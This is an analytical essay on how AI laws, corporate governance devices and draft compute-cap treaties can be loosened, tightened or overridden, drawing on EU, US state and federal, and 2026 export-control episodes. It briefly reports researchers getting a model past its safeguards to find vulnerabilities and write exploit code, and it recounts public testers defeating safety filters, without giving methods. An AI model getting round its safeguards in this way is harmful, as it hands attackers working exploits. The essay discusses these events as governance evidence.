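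*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), a shorter essay based on the same research, argues that yearly reviews are too slow for AI and that the Act's triggers leave the Commission free to do nothing. The later article treats the same triggers as a strength, but the essay's harsher reading fits the text better. Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary" and lists technological developments among the reasons, but it does not specify a test result that would make an amendment necessary.

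The Commission can add high-risk uses to the list, and Article 7(3) lets it remove them, so the essay is also wrong to say that it cannot. Loosening the Act's rules is harder than tightening them, but it does not always require a new law.

Schrepel proposes two other ways to start a review. Under the first, any group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could start one. Under the second, a review would start automatically when an indicator, such as the number of harmful incidents, passed a set level. The Commission would then have to propose a change or explain why none was needed. This would make bad news harder to ignore, but would not force a change because of one unreliable number.

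Some evidence would remain hard to collect even then. Schrepel points out that regulators can count compliance costs and known harms, but cannot observe the products that a rule kept companies from developing. Limited trials and comparisons between countries can help. But a trial of a dangerous AI model could itself cause harm, so regulators may have to accept weaker evidence about a restriction's drawbacks.

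The 14 criteria measure flexibility but not whether the people changing the rules are independent of elected governments. A law that let a minister rewrite every safety limit overnight could score well on several of them. Schrepel recognises that unlimited change would threaten legal certainty, and answers that companies can plan if they know in advance what will trigger a review. Such advance notice does not stop a government from loosening a rule before an election. The scores also describe what the laws allow, so they cannot show whether the Commission will use its powers well.

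### Uuk's more favourable reading

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives a more positive account. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, and had no good way to handle a single model with thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others pointed out this gap in August 2021. Council negotiators raised the issue that November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by late 2022 the member states had agreed to place some duties on general-purpose systems. Parliament proposed its own rules in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

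Schrepel draws the opposite lesson from the same events, arguing that legislators could redesign the Act only because they had not yet adopted it, and that a finished law would have been much harder to change. Schrepel is right that amending a draft is weak evidence about amending a law in force, because the negotiators were already working on the text and needed no new proposal from the Commission. But Uuk's account shows that legislators were working on the problem before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it.

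Uuk's better evidence is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, and more than twenty companies have signed at least part of it. The AI Office can have a code revised without amending the Act. In 2026, legislators simplified the process further by removing the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

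This flexibility also makes the rules easier to loosen. Parliament and the Council can veto a new computing threshold but not a weaker testing standard in the code. Companies help write the code and can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, though they must still obey the Act. Uuk, who helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models, acknowledges that their success depends on enforcement. The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about enforcement.

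### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. Among other things, it must consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply.

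The department can only advise the legislature. If it finds that dangerous models now need only half as much computing power, the old threshold still applies until the legislature passes a new law. The legislature can also ignore the advice, or loosen the law without waiting for it. This prevents a hasty official from changing the definition, but the definition can become outdated.

SB 53 does have one quicker route to relief. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers can then follow that rule instead. Like the EU's new power to limit overlapping duties, this allows relief where protection is equivalent, so officials do not have to judge whether AI has become safer.

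New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish yearly reports and can make rules to carry out the law. New York can therefore adjust more of the details without passing a new statute, though the office cannot change the statute.

Each state's governor can still influence these decisions by appointing the head of the department responsible. A governor who wanted a weaker regime could appoint someone who recommended little or made few rules. California's arrangement limits the damage because such an official could not raise the threshold alone, but New York's would respond faster under a capable official.

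### Two federal freezes without an end date

Two bills in the US Congress would stop some AI activity until a later decision allowed it to resume. Neither has become law.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would freeze the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law expressly ending the freeze. Lifting it would take a majority in the House of Representatives, the president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, where 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate. This is a strong commitment, but it covers only new construction, so developers could keep training more capable models in existing data centres. The freeze might therefore become less useful over time while remaining just as hard to lift.

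The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place. Ending the pause would not require another vote in Congress, so it could happen much sooner. The risk is that the pause would end whether or not the rules were good. A president who wanted it to end could appoint a regulator who would issue weak rules quickly, while a president who opposed AI could appoint one who never finished them.

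A better condition would require the rules to meet a minimum standard, such as naming the tests a model must pass, and would let an independent panel confirm that they meet it. The law could also set a deadline for the regulator to publish a draft. A missed deadline should trigger a vote in Congress, since ending the pause automatically would reward delay.

### Federal bills that set a date

Other federal bills include expiry dates, but for very different provisions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If supporters could not get 60 votes in the Senate, compulsory testing would stop, no matter how dangerous the latest models were.

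Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from 2025, puts the time limit on relief from regulation. AI companies could apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. When a waiver ended, the ordinary rule would apply again. That default is safer, although a company that had built its business around a waiver for eight years would lobby hard to make it permanent.

Some lawmakers have also proposed blocking AI regulation for a fixed period. Schrepel criticises the idea of the United States going without AI regulation for a decade. The Senate rejected that idea in July 2025, when it removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have expired automatically, but an expiry date is a poor safeguard if it comes long after the evidence for the ban is out of date.

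### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

A company can also give power to people outside its ordinary control. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make its board weigh the company's public mission as well as its profits. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They do not approve individual models, so their influence depends on whom they put on the board.

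Anthropic explained in September 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and of the board or the other shareholders. But under what it called "failsafe" provisions, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to have more experience by then and more at stake.

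This schedule makes the arrangement flexible while it is an experiment and harder to undo later. It fits Haubrich and Ritter's argument that being able to wait before committing is valuable. But the investors who can remove the safeguard are the ones whose financial interests it is meant to balance. If a cautious board delayed a profitable model, many of them could want the same change at the same time.

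The trust's protection therefore depends on the size of the supermajority, which the 2023 announcement did not specify. If the threshold were 85% of the votes, for example, a shareholder with 16% could block a change alone, while at 67% opponents would need just over a third. The company's certificate of incorporation sets the actual threshold, and later amendments to it would prevail over anything in the announcement. The protection also depends on who holds the shares, which can change without an amendment.

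### The clauses side by side

| Text | Device | Direction | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: computing threshold | Delegated act, open to objection | Either | A new threshold takes effect after the objection period | Commission; Parliament or Council can block |
| AI Act: delegated powers | Expiry with automatic renewal | Ends flexibility, keeps existing limits | Powers continue for five more years | Parliament or Council can stop renewal |
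| AI Act: Article 112 | Review clause | Either | Rules stay | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council legislate |
| AI Act: Article 46 | Escape clause | Loosens | Full assessment comes first | National authority; Commission settles disputes |
| SB 53 | Yearly recommendations | Either | Definitions stay | California's legislature and governor |
| RAISE Act | Rule-making and yearly reports | Either | Existing rules stay | State office for details; legislature and governor for the statute |
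| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (bill) | Freeze without an end date | Later law loosens | Freeze continues | Congress and the president |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Relaxation condition | Loosens | Pause continues | New regulator |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Sunset clause | Expiry loosens | Testing programme ends | Congress and the president |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Expiring waivers | Expiry tightens | Ordinary rules return | Federal officials |
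| Long-Term Benefit Trust, as described in 2023 | Shareholder supermajority | Either | Trustees keep their powers | Shareholders, if enough agree |

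## Observed cases of governments changing or bypassing AI rules

Governments have loosened or tightened several AI rules, mostly without using escape clauses, overrides, sunsets or supermajority rules. Some amended the law or signed a new order, and one applied a statute written for another purpose.

### Three rules loosened by ordinary means

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal it, and did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without anyone else's approval. Trump cited no new evidence about the dangers of AI and argued that Biden's policy held back innovation. Since he had campaigned on the repeal, keeping the order would probably have done him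 more political harm than revoking it.

Colorado's law of May 2024 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they met in a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget. They could not agree on a revision, so they moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the rest unchanged. The delay gave opponents of the original rules another legislative session in which to remove them, and legislators replaced the law with a narrower one before the new start date.

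In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The Commission had no delegated power to move the dates, so the change needed a new law. Parliament and the Council passed one in July 2026, just before the duties were due to start on 2 August.

None of these governments argued that AI had become safer. The EU still had a reasonable case, since companies can't easily follow unfinished standards. But Colorado and the EU both acted before the duties began, so there were no results to show whether the rules worked. A rule with a distant start date is easier to loosen than one in force because its supporters can't yet cite results.

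### An order that promised not to license

The administration that had repealed Biden's order made the next changes, which tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance from the technology industry and others in the White House. The order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder than Hassett's proposal.

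Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to design the details. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

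This promise limits only the powers in its own section, while section 5 preserves all the powers that other laws give to government departments. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not rely on the promise if an official used an older statute to block a model, as an official did ten days later.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

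Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

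The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), if the models were the controlled items, this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions whether the export rules cover access to a model.

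The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the report was weak evidence that Fable 5 posed a new danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the letter gave no specific evidence to compare with Anthropic's account.

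Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House budget hearing in July, after the models had returned. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision resulted from the government's own risk evaluation and denied that a phone call had prompted it. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

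The administration may have had other motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Nothing published shows that officials meant to punish the company, and they soon restricted a model from its main rival too. But because the letter was private and stated no evidence, outsiders have little way to tell whether officials acted to punish the company or out of caution.

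### Nineteen days later

Two days after the directive, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for details of the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

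On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The voluntary framework was still a month from completion, but officials had already obtained much of the cooperation it was meant to encourage. Bove notes that the company had filed to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

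No official appears to have lost a job over the episode, and the department did not have to win a vote. The political consequences were limited to critical letters, a lawsuit and awkward questions at a hearing on another subject.

### GPT-5.6 limited by request

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. About 20 companies got access, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each one, which OpenAI had not expected. The public release followed on 9 July.

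This time officials made a request rather than issuing a directive. OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so it might have agreed to some limits anyway.

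When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A count of formal orders would therefore understate the government's influence over developers, just as a count of overrides understates its influence over central banks. Because this was a request, there was also no order for a court to review. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that courts would immediately frustrate compulsory licensing that had no basis in statute, but a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue.

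Commentators with different politics have described the result in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it an involuntary approval system. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, calls it de facto licensing. Conner argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner points out there that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of regulation on companies, both small compared with the new arrangements. After revoking that modest published rule, Trump thus acquired much broader control without publishing a rule of his own.

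### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By mid-October, Conner still could not find out which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

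Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive had created the process without legislation and was choosing which companies could release their products. In September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identities of the "trusted partners" and the legal authority for both schemes.

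The government replied on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), citing the letter and index, reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

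The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, material that other statutes protect, and internal advice. The internal advice exemption fits a finished policy poorly, because courts have generally held that an agency cannot treat rules it has adopted as advice. The classification claim may be harder to defeat, since judges usually defer to officials on national security.

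### The cheapest way round an override clause

These episodes differ in how quickly governments could act and in who had to give reasons.

| Episode | Change | Route | Time taken | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2025 | Loosened | New presidential order | One day | The president, in general terms |
| Colorado, 2025–2026 | Loosened | Two amending laws | One special session for the delay, most of a year for the replacement | Legislators, before public votes |
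| EU high-risk duties, 2025–2026 | Loosened | Amending law | About eight months | Commission, Parliament and Council |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tightened, then loosened | Private letter | Three days after release; back 19 days later | A Commerce official, after the models' return |
| GPT-5.6 | Tightened, then loosened | Informal request | 13 days | Mainly OpenAI |

A government that wants to undo a safety body's decision will take the easiest route open to it, so only the difficulty of that route restrains it. In the earlier illustration with safety rules, a tolerated gap of two points gave the ideal strictness of 5 for reassuring evidence (θ = 5). Suppose the same government could amend the law so easily that it would do so over a gap of one point. The officials would then have to concede down to 4, as if the override clause itself were that weak, and making an override harder would not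 change the result.

An override clause therefore matters only if ordinary legislation is harder than using the clause. Strict limits on overrides would not have protected Biden's order, because the next president could revoke all of it in a day. Colorado's legislature needed only ordinary bills and a governor who already wanted changes to change the state's AI law. Amending the AI Act is harder, so an override clause there could have more effect.

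The answer also depends on the decision. A minister who wants to license one refused model before a competitor's launch can't wait eight months for an amendment, since the developer may have replaced the model by then. The override would be the only practical route, so the minister would have to meet its conditions. But a minister who wants a higher computing threshold or a later start date can usually wait. Legislators can also combine many such changes in one bill, which takes less effort per change.

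Making formal overrides harder may also push governments towards routes that the public can't see, much as the requirement to compensate exporters pushed countries from GATT's escape clause towards antidumping duties. One remedy is to apply the same conditions to the outcome, whichever route a government takes. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any government restriction on a model, regardless of the legal authority used. To protect safety rules as well, a law would need to apply those conditions to official permissions. A majority could still repeal that law, so it would restrain ministers acting alone much more than it would restrain a determined legislature.

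### What secrecy does to the override cost

A government loses support over an override only if people notice it. In June the public learned of both restrictions largely because the companies announced them. Anthropic's customers would have noticed anyway, because a product they were using had stopped working.

Outsiders would not notice if a government secretly relaxed a rule. For example, if a large donor's new model scored just above the classified threshold, officials could raise the threshold to exempt it. The developer would release the model on schedule, and it would look like any other launch. No customer would have lost anything, and competitors might not know that the rule had changed. Secrecy therefore protects officials from political backlash mainly when they loosen rules, which is when governments are supposed to need the most restraint. It can also hide favouritism in who gets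 early access. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party trusted-partner status before an election but not the other.

Some secrecy is justified because a published test of hacking ability would reveal to attackers what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. These are reasons to protect the test questions, but they hardly justify keeping a company's customers from knowing which kinds of model the government reviews or who decides. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a regularly updated screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to determine whether they face review. Officials could also publish the date and direction of every change to the threshold without giving its value.

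### The case for discretion

The events of June 2026 can also be read more favourably. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards was, and Congress had passed no law for such a case. The Commerce Department heard of a possible danger, acted within three days of the model's release and withdrew its controls once the company had strengthened its safeguards. GPT-5.6 reached the public less than two weeks after its limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made many changes during the talks. By comparison, undoing the Plan B override took 18 months and a lawsuit, although that order was signed and public. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

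The speed matters, because a regime that could not act for eight months would be worse at handling a dangerous release. But the correction was fast partly because the people who were harmed knew it at once. Anthropic, its customers and the security experts could all complain within days. If officials had wrongly approved a dangerous model, no such group would have complained, and a letter could not have recalled any downloaded copies.

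It is also unclear how much the safeguards needed correcting. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extremely strong. If they were right, users lost a product for 19 days in exchange for a small improvement and more false alarms. Officials may have had classified evidence of a greater danger, which would make the interruption minor by comparison. Without access to any such evidence, neither Congress nor the next developer can learn from the episode when such an order is warranted.

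Officials could have acted just as quickly with more accountability. A law could let them suspend a model immediately for up to 30 days, if they gave their reasons to a court and to Congress within a week, in secret where necessary. After 30 days, the suspension would end unless the court or an independent body extended it. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, so officials could have done everything they did in June within that limit.

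## Proposed AI agreements and regulators, and how they would loosen or end

No treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, focusing mostly on what the limits should be and how inspectors would enforce them. A government deciding whether to sign would also want to know how the limits would rise once AI became safer, and how it could withdraw if they never rose.

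Finke concentrates on those two questions. It imagines an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power for any single training run. A few states outside the agreement would have AI industries, though weaker ones. No member could switch off another's data centres, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would rise in steps as members met the conditions for relaxing it. AI would keep improving in the meantime, because better data and training methods need no extra computing power.

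### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges each kind of condition by four criteria. An accurate condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. A verifiable condition leaves no room for dispute about whether members have met it. Sovereignty matters because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. Signatories will also trust a condition more if it has precedent in successful treaties.

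Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted inspections that no international body had carried out before. Less worried governments would care more about the other three criteria and might prefer a simple expiry date.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
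|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

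These are one researcher's judgements, and a few are debatable. Finke describes the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but rates it as medium in the summary. The high verifiability of "no incidents" also seems generous, since Finke admits it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a year without incidents under the cap would be weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful models it prevents.

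A treaty with no condition for relaxing it can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties can agree to end it, and in rare cases one party can leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. A fixed end date avoids such legal arguments, but companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend its last year preparing much larger training runs. A global project would let its members share the work and slow down together, but any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the cap in place by staying out.

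Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with high accuracy. A council of experts could judge it by assessing whether ending the cap would make a catastrophe substantially more likely over the next 25 years. But governments may disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept, or about how to weigh mass unemployment against extinction. Alternatively, the agreement could list technical problems that researchers must solve before the cap ends.

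Writing such a list is hard. Finke describes a test of filters that block harmful requests to a model. Recruited testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised its cap just before the filters failed.

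### Five years to write the conditions

Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the cap now and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke would impose the cap from the start.

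The agreement would last five years, during which its members would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. They would also need the members' approval, because an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that many governments considered too lax or too strict. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

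A weakness of this plan is that the cap would presumably expire after five years if the members agreed on neither conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to race could end the cap simply by refusing to agree. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to agree. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 49%. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead require the agreement of a chosen group. If that group were the United States and China, the chance would fall to about 4%.

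Founders could also reverse the default and keep the cap until members accepted conditions for raising it. Deadlock would then be safer, but a government that came to think the cap unnecessary might have to wait indefinitely, and fewer governments might sign.

### Where the four months come from

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The leading members would want to be free of the cap before construction ends. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four.

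This works only if members notice the construction when it starts. If they found out two months late and gave notice immediately, they would remain bound for two months after the data centre opened. That delay might not matter much, because the newcomer would still have to train a model and would at first only match what members could already do under the cap.

With a lower cap, construction times would give members no useful warning. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier training run, but the two draft treaties discussed below set it at 10²⁴ computing operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, would reach that in about 23 days. A state that already had the chips would not need a new data centre, so members would have to watch chip sales instead.

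Finke's calculation also considers only the state that wants to leave. The other members need time to respond, and a departing state could spend its four months' notice assembling chips and data, then start a much larger run the day after the notice expired. Finke accepts that the right period would change if construction became faster or if members could monitor computing power in other countries.

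### Two draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. Its draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

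An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts by consensus, so either country can block a proposal. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees. Other members of the agreement can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

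Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the cap against short-term pressure to relax it. But it also lets either country block a lower cap, which could matter as much. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for the three years between review conferences, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 27 times as many. The draft would prohibit research into better training methods to prevent this. If some research continued despite the ban, the cap would allow more capable models each year unless both countries agreed to lower it.

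The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end an emergency restriction by withholding approval. The Council must also agree to any inspection of a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their intelligence agencies to check on each other.

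The treaty text sets no conditions for relaxing its restrictions. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a safety research field with years of proven success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The United States and China would have to decide together whether the conditions had been met.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, starts from the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but leaves more undecided. The members would meet at least once a year to review the cap, and would negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust it. The agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. An outside panel should check this evidence, because the agency would be judging its own research and might want to build the systems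 it had spent years studying. The draft does not say who could change the cap if the negotiations failed.

| | Finke's recommendation | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, perhaps two more | Unlimited | No end date |
| Who can change the cap | Members, after a new organisation proposes conditions | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | An agency that members have yet to create |
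| Amendment | Not specified | Consensus of the Executive Council | Not specified |
| Review | When the five years end | Every three years | At least yearly |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months | 12 months | Six months |
| Supermajority rule | None | None | None |

Neither draft treaty has a supermajority rule in its provisions on voting, amendment, review or withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require unanimity among very few states, and Miotti specifies no voting rule. If the Executive Council grew to ten members, consensus would give each a veto, while a two-thirds rule would let seven overrule three. But the United States and China would be unlikely to join a body that could outvote them on this subject, so a supermajority rule might also have to require both their votes.

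### How states have left arms-control treaties

Both drafts copy their withdrawal clauses from arms control treaties. A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its decision, but it alone judges whether the condition is met, so no one else can enforce it.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. Russia disagreed but could not stop the withdrawal, which took effect six months later. The next day Russia announced it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear weapons treaty that had never come into force.

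North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a state can misuse a notice period. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the announcement one day before the three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many members still do not recognise the exit. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its programme. An AI treaty should state that a suspended notice period restarts from the beginning if the state revives its withdrawal.

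The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years at a time. They let it expire in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect only in February 2011. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The parties extended it by the full five years shortly before the deadline in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Finke's plan would have a similar structure, with a fixed term and one short extension, and would depend on the members being on good enough terms to negotiate when the deadline arrived.

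The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships. It bound its members for about 14 years, and any member could end it for everyone at that point or later by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no state outside the agreement could catch up. But several members broke the naval treaty in spirit or outright, and a single case cannot show that the lack of an early exit made the others comply.

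### Why one exit could end an AI agreement

The American steel tariffs of 2002 gave other countries no reason to abandon the whole trading system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also survived North Korea's withdrawal, partly because most members would have gained nothing by building nuclear weapons in response.

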